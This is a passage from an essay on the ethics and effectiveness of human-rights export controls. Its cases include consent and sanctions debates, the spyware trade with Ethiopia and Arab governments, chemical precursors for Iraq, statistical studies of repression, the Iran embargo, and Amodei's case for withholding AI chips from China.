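Someone who prefers a majority vote has to decide who gets to vote. Parry illustrates this with an imaginary vote on capping footballers' pay. Fans of the richest clubs would vote against the cap, fans of all clubs would vote for it, and the British public would vote against it because they want the best players to play in Britain. Another vote can't settle which of these groups should decide, because someone would first have to choose who votes in that one too.

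If every citizen of the ministry's country has a say, the police who carry out the abuse help decide whether to prevent it. A majority that persecutes a minority could also veto the minority's protection. Giving only the victims a say leaves out the shopkeeper whose son's murder may go unsolved. Parry considers giving a say to everyone who would be seriously affected, which could include people in neighbouring countries and citizens of the intervening state who have to pay for the intervention. For an export restriction, that would presumably include workers at the firm that loses the contract.

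The method in the table partly avoids the problem, because each person's view changes only the weight given to her own gain or loss. The workers' opinions would affect how much their lost wages count, but wouldn't cancel a dissident's interest in staying out of prison. The practical problem of finding out what people think remains.

### What could stand in for consent

A government that searches phones to find its critics makes people afraid to say what they think of the searches. If outsiders insisted on explicit consent before helping, a regime could block help by silencing its people. People who can speak may still be misinformed, or afraid of the government or of opposition groups that want foreign pressure. Some may believe the regime's ideology. Parry imagines North Koreans rejecting outside help because they think the Kim family has a divine right to rule. It seems wrong to withhold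 help solely because of that belief, but it's also disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they aren't competent to judge their own situation.

Export officials have one advantage over someone trying to stop a massacre, which is that they usually have months to make enquiries. There are several possible substitutes for asking everyone directly:

- *Opposition movements* may have many supporters and know how the police behave. But their leaders often hope to govern, and may accept more hardship for the population than the population would. Walzer doubts that foreigners can tell which side in a civil war has majority support.
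- *Exiles* can speak more freely. However, people often leave because they disagree with those who stay, and they won't bear the costs of a restriction. Parry notes that the political opinions of Cubans and Iranians in the United States often differ from those of people still in Cuba and Iran.
- *Surveys* reach people who will live with the result, if they dare to answer honestly. Smartphones make it easier to contact them without going through the government, though this is less reassuring when the export in question is a tool for searching phones.
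- *People elsewhere who have been through something similar* may understand the choice better than exiles do. Parry mentions surveys of Liberians about the UN peacekeeping operation in their country.

Parry suggests consulting several of these groups and combining their answers. If exiles, unions and respondents to a confidential survey all favoured a restriction, that would be a good sign, since they are unlikely to share the same bias.

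Officials can also look at what people decided when they were free to decide. In an argument Parry discusses, Massimo Renzo compares a country that has lost its freedom to an unconscious patient. A doctor may normally give such a patient a blood transfusion, but not if the patient has a tattoo refusing one. Renzo proposes that self-governing states sign treaties setting out what help they would accept if they lost the ability to choose.

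A decent government that fears it may be overthrown could ask its suppliers in advance to cut off parts, updates and maintenance if someone seized power by force. The suppliers would then be carrying out a decision by the country's own elected government. Such a request would have less authority if the government made it mainly to deter its lawful opponents.

When there is no past decision to go by, Renzo would ask what the people would choose if they could. Fabre argues similarly in her work on war that an intervener may proceed if it has good reason to presume the victims would consent. An official applying this standard might imagine a population that agrees with him, which Renzo tries to prevent by requiring the answer to follow from the community's own values. A doctor who knows a patient is fiercely independent may have to respect that, even if he would choose the treatment himself.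 An official should likewise be able to describe a population that would say no, such as one that recently won independence and would rather deal with its own police than accept protection from its former rulers.

If none of this gives a clear answer, someone has to decide how to interpret the population's silence. Parry suggests that silence may be enough when the abuse is extreme and the action carries little risk for the population and does no more than prevent the abuse. Explicit consent may be necessary when the abuse is milder and the action is riskier or more ambitious. Refusing to export a single police tool meets the conditions about risk and scope fairly well. A broad restriction on computers does not, because it would affect hospitals and schools for years, so it needs better evidence that people want it.

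### Did black South Africans want sanctions?

During the 1980s, opponents of apartheid argued about whether foreign countries should impose sanctions on South Africa and whether foreign companies should leave. The government had a particularly weak claim to speak for the country because it denied most of the population a vote in national elections. Both sides therefore claimed to know what black South Africans wanted.

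The exiled African National Congress and the Anglican church leader Desmond Tutu called for sanctions on South Africa. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the large Zulu movement Inkatha, opposed them because he thought they would hurt black workers. Outsiders who wanted to defer to black leaders therefore had to choose which ones to believe.

Walzer wrote in 1980 that politically active black South Africans described their people as slaves in all but name and called for measures short of military intervention, such as an economic boycott. He explained in a footnote that he was relying on leaflets and political meetings in the United States, which presumably represented supporters of a boycott better than people who feared losing their jobs.

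Surveys of black South Africans seemed to contradict each other. In 1984, the sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer found that about three quarters of the black factory workers he surveyed opposed disinvestment, the withdrawal of foreign companies and capital. The next year, Mark Orkin surveyed black people in South African cities and offered a middle option. About a quarter wanted all foreign investment to stop, about a quarter wanted it to continue freely, and about half wanted to allow it only if companies pressed for an end to apartheid and recognised the unions their workers chose.

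Campaigners could therefore say that three quarters supported some form of disinvestment, and their opponents could say that three quarters didn't want complete withdrawal. The two surveys also covered different people. South African security law made it risky to call for sanctions in public, so some respondents may have hidden their support.

This evidence shows neither that black South Africans consented to complete withdrawal nor that they clearly and freely refused all sanctions. Whether outsiders were entitled to act therefore depends on what they should do when the evidence is mixed. On Parry's suggestion, the great injustice of apartheid counts in favour of acting without explicit consent, while the risk to people's jobs counts against it. Orkin's middle option suggests that opinion surveys are more useful for choosing between measures than for getting a simple yes or no to sanctions.

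The views of those who stood to lose most deserve extra attention. COSATU, a mostly black federation of South African trade unions founded in 1985, supported sanctions although they put its members' jobs at risk. According to Parry, a risk is a weaker objection when the people who bear it accept it. But the unions couldn't accept that risk for unemployed people or rural families, who might also suffer if the economy shrank.

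Most of this argument was about measures that could destroy people's livelihoods, though how much harm they actually did is a separate empirical question. A worker could oppose disinvestment and still be glad if foreign companies stopped selling equipment to the police who raided her street. A population's opposition to broad sanctions is therefore only weak evidence that it opposes a narrow restriction, and support for a narrow restriction doesn't imply support for broad sanctions.

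### Who decides which regimes are illiberal?

Somebody also has to decide which governments are bad enough to justify restricting exports to them. An official could try to avoid political favouritism by using a published democracy index, but the indices disagree about borderline countries. For 2024, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classed India as an electoral autocracy, the American organisation Freedom House rated it "partly free", and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company, rated it a "flawed democracy". A rule against exports to autocracies would cover India if it used V-Dem's index but not if it used the Economist Intelligence Unit's.

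Ratings of democracy in the United States differed less seriously, but enough to be embarrassing for a state that judges others. V-Dem placed it in its highest category, liberal democracy, and Freedom House called it "free". The Economist Intelligence Unit rated it a flawed democracy, the same category as India. These ratings cover the year before Donald Trump's second administration began.

Democracy indices rate countries differently partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's categories depend on whether elections are free and fair, and then on legal protections and limits on the executive. Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture. A country could lose points on that last index because few people vote or join parties, which is weak evidence of whether its police search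 phones unlawfully.

For that reason, an index is more useful as a warning than as a rule. A low score is a reason to look closely at the interior ministry, but a police force with a record of abuse remains a concern even in a country with a high score. Judging the end user instead of the whole country also lets officials refuse a sale without declaring a foreign people unfree.

Another possibility is to take the decision away from individual states. *A Case for Global Democracy*, by the political scientists Dufek and Mochťak, considers whether global democratic institutions should decide on arms exports to non-democratic countries, because Western governments say they promote democracy while selling arms that often obstruct it. People in the buying country would have some say in the decision. Dufek and Mochťak reject the idea, partly because states are still the main actors with the power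 to act. For now, a government with its own interests will usually make the decision.

### When the protector is a hypocrite

Critics have good evidence that an exporting country's own interests influence its export controls. The historians Krige and Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that from the 1970s the American system's main goal was to keep the country at least one generation ahead of its competitors and enemies in militarily significant technology. Those competitors included American allies. In 1984 the British computer maker ICL complained in an internal memo of American "technological imperialism", and suggested that controls supposedly meant for security were keeping American firms ahead of their Western rivals.

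Krige and Daniels expect similar complaints about the 2022 chip controls, which they say force foreign firms to follow rules meant to secure American market dominance and military power. In a reply to them in Issues in Science and Technology, a Yale legal scholar goes further and argues that export controls reflect and reinforce racial and economic hierarchies.

Postcolonial critics make a similar criticism of arms control, including the kind that is supposed to protect people. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* (Stavrianakis, 2018) argues that imperial hierarchy still underlies the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, even though all states are formally equal in the UN. The treaty requires members to consider the risk to human rights before they approve an export, but it doesn't cover weapons that states buy from their own industries. Stavrianakis also thinks this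 way of protecting people hardly addresses arms sales between Western countries. Britain, a member, went on exporting arms to Saudi Arabia and its partners for the war in Yemen, although campaigners had welcomed the treaty as a victory for humanitarian principles.

Stavrianakis also cites historians who found that late nineteenth-century attempts to limit weapons in the colonies mixed humanitarian aims with economic and strategic ones. Colonial governments had an interest in keeping their subjects badly armed. A restriction presented as protecting a people can therefore protect the foreigners who oppress them.

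Some of the unequal treatment is unavoidable rather than hypocritical. Export restrictions can't constrain a state that makes its own weapons, so the burden inevitably falls on countries that import them, many of which are poor. But that doesn't explain the sales to Saudi Arabia, which British ministers could have stopped.

Hypocrisy weakens a state's standing to criticise others more than it weakens the protection its export restrictions provide. If a man with several convictions for drunk driving hides a drunk friend's car keys, the friend can reasonably tell him not to lecture, but the roads are as safe as if anyone else had hidden them. In the last chapter of *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre considers French governments of the 1990s, which demanded democratic reforms in return for aid while France sold weapons to dictators. She argues that states with poor records don't always lose their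 standing to condemn those they sanction, and that double standards are sometimes justified. If a state refuses to sell phone equipment to an abusive ministry in a hostile country but sells it to an equally abusive one in a friendly country, dissidents in the friendly country have a serious complaint. But selling to both ministries wouldn't help those dissidents and would endanger more people.

Bad motives matter because they help predict what officials will do. Besides overlooking abuses by its friends, a government that mainly wants to weaken its rivals will probably restrict exports to them too much, refusing them weather computers as readily as police databases. It may also relax a restriction when its interests change, as the United States did for China in 1983, even if the abuse continues. People who arranged their lives around the protection would then be exposed to that abuse.

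Selective enforcement can also make the protection less effective. If a ruler can get the equipment by hosting a foreign military base, he has a reason to change his alliances instead of reforming his police. A friendly country that can buy freely may pass the goods on to one that can't. These effects reduce the share of harm that a restriction prevents, so a consequentialist should count them even if she doesn't care about hypocrisy.

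Officials' decisions are easier to check than their motives. If a government has refused police equipment to a friendly ministry when it had no security reason to do so, that's much better evidence of concern for foreigners than anything it says about a rival. Rules can also leave less room for favouritism. The EU's ban on torture goods depends on the product, so officials don't have to distinguish between friendly and unfriendly governments.

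## What human-rights export controls have achieved

The EU's ban on torture goods is one of a small group of rules that restrict exports partly to protect people abroad. The others cover police equipment, conventional arms and surveillance software. All require officials to judge the risk of abuse, but they differ widely in how much risk is enough to refuse a sale.

### The legal tests

| Rule | Main goods covered | When officials must refuse |
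|---|---|---|
| US crime-control policy | Police equipment | Never strictly, but a risk of abuse removes the presumption in favour of the sale |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Conventional arms | They know the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Conventional arms | An "overriding risk" of serious violations remains after safeguards |
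| EU arms-export criterion | Military equipment | There is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Surveillance technology | Never strictly, but they must take the risk into account |

The American policy goes back to 1974, when, according to CSIS, the public objected to news that a company was considering selling voice-recognition technology to the Soviet Union. It now covers items such as stun guns, batons, restraints, fingerprint analysers and polygraphs (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2023). Officials generally look favourably on applications unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that the buyer will use the items to violate human rights. That wording, from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Crime control and detection* (checked in February 2026), doesn't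 specify how large the risk has to be.

When licensing exports of crime-control items, officials used to consider whether the destination country had violated human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) revised that policy and extended human-rights review to almost all other items that need a licence. Under the current text, officials apply the crime-control test to any of these other items that a buyer could use "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". This would include phone-extraction equipment, whatever the original reason for controlling it.

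The policy has also shrunk in one respect. At the end of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Crime control and detection* had separate rules for firearms, which required officials to consider political violence and human rights in the destination country. The 2026 text, which includes an amendment from September 2025, no longer contains those rules.

The regulation lists three purposes for these controls: to deter abuses, to distance the United States from them, and to avoid contributing to civil disorder. Deterrence is a form of leverage, and distancing is a way to avoid complicity. The protective argument is about denying abusers the means to commit abuse, which isn't clearly one of the three purposes.

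The Entity List applies to organisations rather than goods. Officials can add an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe it has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign-policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts promoting human rights among those interests. It has listed many Chinese organisations for abuses against Uyghurs, and several companies whose technology foreign governments used to target journalists and opposition politicians.

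Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty applies only when officials *know* what the buyer would do, so most decisions fall under Article 7. That article requires the exporting state to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit serious violations, consider safeguards, and refuse if the remaining risk is "overriding". The treaty doesn't define "overriding". Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse when a violation was more likely than not, while New Zealand understood the word to mean a substantial risk. The Swiss reading would apparently allow a state to approve a sale with a 40% chance of contributing to torture.

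The EU's arms-export criterion is stricter because it applies when there is a clear risk that exports might be used for internal repression, even if they probably won't be. Internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention and disappearances. In its original 2008 form, the criterion also applied to listed dual-use goods if there were serious grounds for believing that an army or internal security force would use them.

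Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, requires licences for exporting listed surveillance tools, and officials must consider human rights when deciding whether to grant them. Under a "catch-all" clause, officials can also require a licence for an unlisted surveillance tool that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters have to notify officials only if they are aware of such an intention. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interprets "aware" as having "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". Exporters are supposed to investigate before they sell, but they don't have to notify officials if they find only a possibility of abuse.

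The clause is also limited to products whose main purpose is covert surveillance of people. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, points out that this leaves it unclear whether the clause covers facial recognition, because police often use the technology on footage from visible cameras.

Under these tests, officials consider how likely and how serious the harm is, but they don't have to show that refusing an export would prevent any of it. Like the British criterion in the F-35 case, the tests therefore suit the complicity argument better than the protective one. Whether the rules also protect anyone depends on what buyers do after a refusal.

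### Spyware in Ethiopia and the Arab Spring

In March 2011, protesters entered the offices of Egypt's state security service and found an offer from Gamma International, a British-German company, to supply the surveillance program FinFisher. Journalists who reached Tripoli that summer found a monitoring centre equipped by the French firm Amesys. In *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, testimony to an American commission on human rights in Europe, Maurer (2016) describes how the archives of fallen Arab governments exposed a trade that outsiders had known little about.

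The spyware FinFisher could copy messages and photographs from a phone, track its location and record calls. By 2013, researchers had found evidence that the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar were using it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). Gamma denied at the time that the software the researchers had identified was FinFisher. In 2021, a French court indicted four Amesys executives for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges, and the cases are still open.

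Ethiopia's government used spyware to monitor its opponents abroad. In 2013, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found a copy of the spyware FinFisher that used photographs of an Ethiopian opposition group as bait. An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland then sued Ethiopia, alleging that the program had recorded his internet calls. An appeals court in Washington dismissed the suit in 2017 because the alleged wrong hadn't taken place entirely in the United States.

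In December 2013, someone sent infected files to journalists in Belgium and the United States who worked for ESAT, an Ethiopian opposition broadcaster. Citizen Lab traced the spyware to an Italian company, Hacking Team, and concluded that the Ethiopian government was probably behind the attack. In 2017, Citizen Lab reported that Ethiopian dissidents in several countries had received spyware from another supplier, the Israeli firm Cyberbit.

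Existing export control lists didn't cover some of the products that worried human rights groups, so France and Britain proposed additions to the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013, its members agreed to control two kinds of technology. One is equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device works. The other is systems that search internet traffic across a large network for particular people and map their contacts.

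Maurer credits these additions with introducing human rights into an arrangement meant for international security, but they contain no human-rights test. They describe products, and each member decides who may buy them. Italy, for example, had given Hacking Team a blanket licence to export worldwide. In July 2015, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, which revealed customers in more than twenty countries, including Sudan. The Italian government withdrew the licence the following spring.

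The United States took much longer to apply the new controls. Its draft rule of May 2015 included a policy of denying export licenses by default and mentioned undiscovered software flaws, which security researchers routinely look for and report so that companies can fix them. Google, Cisco and many researchers objected that the rule would make everyone's computers less safe, and even some groups that had asked for controls were worried. The Wassenaar members added exceptions for security work in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. The delay was partly due to bad drafting, but it also illustrates a drawback of controlling tools that both attackers and defenders use.

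Ethiopia's purchases suggest that a determined government can replace one supplier with another. They don't show what would have happened if Britain, Germany, Italy and Israel had all refused. Delaying the purchases might also have helped, because in 2018 a new prime minister released thousands of political prisoners and allowed ESAT to work in the country.

There is better evidence that export rules can change what companies do. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher's German businesses over unlicensed exports to Turkey. The group became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. The United States put Sandvine, a Canadian network-equipment company, on the Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and mass monitoring. Officials removed it eight months later, after it had left 32 non-democratic countries and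 promised to leave 24 more. The listing had a large effect on Sandvine, but nobody has shown how much surveillance it prevented in those countries.

### How often Europe refuses

In 2024, EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance technology to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Nearly three quarters of the applications were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Governments approved 293 exports and refused 13, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023.

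That is about four refusals for every hundred approvals. Other dual-use goods had between two and three refusals for every hundred individual licences, so officials seem slightly stricter about surveillance technology. These figures may understate the effect of the rules, because some companies presumably don't apply when they expect to be refused. They may also overstate it, because a refused buyer can try another country.

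No one can tell from the published figures whether governments refused the right sales. The 2021 law requires the Commission to report on applications by item and destination, but the Commission's guidelines have governments list items and destinations separately. A reader can learn that someone applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export to Azerbaijan, but not whether it was the same application. The Commission says there are so few exporters that fuller figures could identify them.

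Human Rights Watch tried to fill the gap with freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states. Only seven sent their data, and France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, did not. The replies showed that Bulgaria had approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, when there was already evidence that the authorities there used such tools against journalists. Poland approved the export of an interception system to Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry replied that it had assessed the danger to human rights and found none, although Rwanda's government has a long record of spying on its critics.

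Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) covers licences from 2018 to 2023, both before and after the new law. These cases are good evidence that the law doesn't reliably stop exports to abusive governments. It's unclear whether these exports harmed anyone, because the data doesn't include the product, the seller or the agency that used it.

The law may not even cover the phone equipment in the interior ministry example. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes such equipment and has exported it to India every year since 2023. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that these tools may not count as surveillance technology because they weren't specially designed for covert surveillance. Their use is usually not covert, since the phone's owner knows that the police have taken it. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian police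 had used MSAB's tools against dissidents, but such use wouldn't affect whether the exception applies, because that depends on how the tool works.

In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole dual-use law, with a public consultation to follow in July.

### Chemicals for Iraq

Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983, and UN investigators confirmed in March 1984 that it had used mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. Its chemical weapons programme relied on imports. German firms supplied much of the equipment for its main plant near Samarra, and foreign traders supplied the precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons. One precursor, thiodiglycol, is commonly used in inks and textile dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction.

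Several governments restricted exports of chemical weapon precursors in 1984, but their lists differed, so a trader refused in one country could buy in another. Australia invited them to discuss their controls, and fifteen countries held the first meeting of what became the Australia Group in Brussels in June 1985. At first, members controlled a few chemicals and only warned their industries about others.

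Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, kept Iraq supplied despite these efforts. He bought thiodiglycol from the United States and Japan and shipped more than a thousand tonnes of it to Iraq by indirect routes. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft used mustard gas and nerve agents to attack Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. By the usual estimates, between 3,200 and 5,000 people died.

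A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and he was eventually sentenced to sixteen and a half years. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence didn't show that he knew of the government's genocidal intent. Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty would be similarly hard to apply to an official who suspects what a buyer is planning but doesn't know.

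The Australia Group had existed for almost three years when Halabja was attacked, so it was not a response to the attack. Halabja is evidence that weak controls can fail, but it's harder to say whether strong ones would have saved the town. If van Anraat was as important a supplier as the Dutch courts thought, stopping his shipments in 1985 might have left Iraq with much less mustard gas. But the attack also involved nerve agents, which need different precursors, and Iraq was building plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors.

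Chemical exports are in some ways easier to restrict than spyware. An army that uses up its mustard gas has to make more, which takes tonnes of material that customs officers can find. A security service can keep using the same program against new targets. Still, Syria's government built up a stock of sarin and used it on the suburbs of Damascus in 2013, nearly three decades after the Australia Group first met.

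The American response to Halabja also shows how little weight a government may give to people it has no security reason to protect. In September 1988, the Senate passed a bill to sanction Iraq for gassing the Kurds. The Reagan administration, which had supported Iraq against Iran, opposed the bill, and it never became law.

### Do imported weapons and cameras increase repression?

Statistical research on arms has tested whether imports go together with abuse, which doesn't quite show whether restricting exports would protect people. In a 1999 study, Shannon Lindsey Blanton compared developing countries' arms imports from 1982 to 1992 with their records on torture, political imprisonment and killings, while allowing for other causes of repression such as poverty and war. Countries that imported more arms tended to have worse records, and she concluded that arms make repression more feasible.

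de Soysa, Jackson and Ormhaug (2010), in *Tools of the torturer?*, looked at small arms, which police and militias are more likely to use on civilians than tanks or aircraft. Using trade data for 1992 to 2004, they also found that countries with higher imports had worse records, but they describe the effect as "substantively quite small". The danger was much greater in autocracies than in democracies. They add that the total effect might be large, because civil wars need a lot of small arms and lead to terrible abuses.

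Both results are consistent with arms causing repression, but a ruler who expects unrest may buy rifles and arrest his opponents for the same reason, and he might have arrested them without the rifles. Neither study examined what happened when a supplier refused to sell. If small arms have a small effect, restricting them can prevent only a small share of the harm in an average year, though perhaps more where an autocrat has few other suppliers.

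The best evidence that a surveillance technology helps a government control its population comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, used reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government procurement contracts. It found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

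One study used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduces protests. People are more likely to protest on fine days, and officials can't control the weather, so fine days provide something close to an experiment. In places where the police had bought more facial recognition, fine weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence that the technology reduced protests than a simple correlation between the two would be. It can't show that a foreign restriction would have helped, however, because the police bought the systems from Chinese firms.

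In another paper that year, the same four economists found that China was more likely than other countries to export facial recognition, and that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China in years when they had domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI sales from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but a government that is becoming more repressive would probably buy cameras anyway, so this is weak evidence that the technology caused the decline. The findings do suggest that if Western countries restricted exports of finished systems, buyers would often turn to China. CSIS makes a similar point about Huawei, Hikvision and other Chinese suppliers.

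American companies helped build China's surveillance system, according to a September 2025 Associated Press investigation. Its reporters used leaked emails and databases, procurement records and interviews, and found that IBM, Dell, Cisco and others had sold technology to Chinese police forces and surveillance contractors over many years. Most of the companies that responded said they had complied with export law, which, if true, shows how little the law covered.

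In one case, a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's police software went on to develop a similar product, which the authorities used in Xinjiang to pick out people for detention. A supporter of restrictions could argue that withholding the original software would have denied the company a model to copy, while a sceptic could argue that the company would have written such software a few years later. The investigation is good evidence of who supplied what, but it can't settle that disagreement because we can't observe what would have happened if China had not had American technology.

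People sometimes cite research on economic sanctions to argue against export restrictions in general. Dursun Peksen compared countries under sanctions with others between 1981 and 2000, and reported in 2009 that sanctions were followed by more torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, and that extensive sanctions had worse effects than partial ones. But governments usually impose sanctions on countries where conditions are already deteriorating, which makes sanctions look more harmful than they are. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier tried to correct for this in a 2020 study of American sanctions. They found no harm to basic human rights and some improvement in women's rights.

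Their result depends on how well their statistical model explains which countries are sanctioned, so it doesn't refute Peksen. But it does mean the harm isn't established, and there is even less reason to assume that refusing to sell a single tool would cause it.

No study seems to have directly measured whether a control on surveillance exports reduced abuse. One reason is that researchers would need to know which tools reached which police forces, and governments keep most of that information secret. They would also need to count the victims of covert surveillance, many of whom never learn they were watched. If the EU published its licences by item and destination, researchers could at least compare countries that lost access to European tools with similar countries that didn't. Until someone makes such a comparison, supporters of surveillance controls can cite plausible mechanisms and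 changes in company behaviour, but no measured reduction in arrests or torture.

### What Iranians couldn't download

The United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995, mainly because of terrorism and weapons programmes. In May 2009, Microsoft cut off its instant-messaging service there because of the sanctions, and Google didn't let Iranians download its Chrome browser. A month later, millions of Iranians protested against a disputed presidential election, and many relied on the internet to organise and send out pictures of the police response.

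The American embargo kept communication tools from protesters in Iran but did not stop the government from buying surveillance equipment elsewhere. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a European company, supplied equipment for monitoring calls, and the Chinese firm ZTE later sold Iran's main telecoms company a system that could monitor phone and internet traffic.

In March 2010, the US Treasury issued a general licence that let companies provide free services for personal communication, such as email, chat and social networks, to people in Iran without applying for permission. The Treasury extended it to phones, computers and paid services in May 2013, two weeks before Iran's presidential election. In September 2022, Iran restricted internet access during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested by the morality police. The Treasury then added cloud services and video calls,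 and dropped the condition that communications be "personal", which companies had found difficult to check.

The embargo was never meant to protect people from their own government, so its effects aren't direct evidence against restrictions that are. But a protective restriction could easily do the same damage if it applied to a whole country instead of a particular ministry. People who lose access to foreign services may also move to domestic ones, which their government can monitor more easily.

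The exceptions only partly repaired the damage, because many companies kept refusing Iranian customers. In 2018, the workplace messaging service Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran, including some who lived elsewhere. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, restricted Iranian accounts in 2019 and restored them in 2021, after obtaining a licence of its own. A general licence allows a company to serve Iranians but doesn't require it to, and a company that earns almost nothing in Iran has little reason to pay lawyers to find out what is allowed.

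## Withholding advanced AI chips from authoritarian states

The abuse that export controls would prevent is harder to predict for AI chips than for spyware. A chip could end up in a hospital or a police data centre, and the worst abuse that people fear from such chips hasn't happened anywhere yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the best-known argument for withholding them to protect people from their own rulers.

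### Rulers who need fewer people

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* concerns what he calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thinks it could arrive within one or two years, though it might take much longer.

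He argues that dictators rely on police officers, soldiers and censors to carry out repression, and that most of these people will not commit unlimited cruelty. Powerful AI could do their work without those limits. A government could use it to read all the country's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the regime (including people who have never openly said so), and break up opposition before it grows. It could also shape people's opinions through AI companions that get to know them over years, and send armed drones against anyone who still resisted.

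Amodei thinks such a regime would be very difficult to reform or overthrow, partly because its people would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. He considers the Chinese people the most likely victims and notes that they have no say in what their government does. He concludes that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He considers chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and he expects those years to be the critical ones.

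Events in 1989 suggest that the limit he describes is real but unreliable. In Leipzig that October, East German security forces faced about 70,000 marchers and didn't shoot, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In Beijing that May, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, and his army went in under other commanders.

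Surveillance alone wouldn't remove a ruler's need for helpers, because someone would still have to arrest the dissidents it identified. But it would reduce the number needed, and a few thousand loyal officers are easier to find than a few million. Amodei's full argument therefore depends on machines that can use force, although machines that can only read and listen are enough for a weaker version, in which a ruler still needs people but far fewer of them.

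The claim that repression might become permanent is harder to assess. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. A ruler who can watch the whole population may still lose power to his own generals. He could have AI watch the generals too, but then whoever controls the AI becomes a threat to him. But a coup often replaces the ruler and leaves the regime in place, so the repression may continue. Until someone explains how AI would settle struggles over succession, it seems safer to assume that entrenched repression would last decades rather than forever.

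### If China could never threaten anyone else

Amodei also worries about conquest. If one country's military controlled powerful AI and no other country had anything comparable, he doesn't see how the others could defend themselves.

Applying the removal test means setting this security reason aside, which Amodei partly does himself. He says that preventing AI-enabled autocracy would still be important even if the world were divided among several powers that could each repress their own people but could not defeat one another. The protective reason therefore holds without the security reason.

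Without the danger of conquest, it's less clear that a complete ban on chip sales is justified. The ban would have to do enough good to outweigh the harm to Chinese patients, students and businesses, which Amodei doesn't consider. He compares selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That comparison is reasonable if the danger is war, but poor if the danger is to Chinese citizens, because they can benefit a good deal from computers and not at all from nuclear weapons.

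Amodei's ranking of dangerous governments also seems to depend on security. He is less worried about undemocratic countries that host large data centres but don't develop frontier models, because they can't push the technology forward. He accepts, though, that such a government could seize the data centre. It could then run the model against a dissident, who has little reason to care who invented it. Refusing chips might protect her better than it would protect a dissident in China, because her government has no chip industry of its own. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of these countries, since Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in it in 2025. But Amodei also lists democratic governments and AI companies among the possible abusers, and wants democracies to rule out mass surveillance of their own citizens.

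In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned the argument into policy proposals. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), so American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and their government uses near-frontier AI throughout its economy, armed forces and hacking operations. The paper repeats Amodei's point about human enforcers and adds that frontier AI would make the kind of surveillance already used in Xinjiang cheaper and more pervasive.

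A lead over China in AI is a sensible goal for security, because armies and hackers compete with each other, but it does much less for people in China. If the police have a model good enough to find a dissident, she is no safer because an American company has a better one. Her safety depends on how capable the police model is, and a lead of 12 to 24 months delays each improvement by only that long. Amodei thinks a lead could do more if it gave a coalition of democracies a dominant position in AI, which they could use to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But this would help Chinese citizens only if the coalition chose to use its leverage on their behalf.

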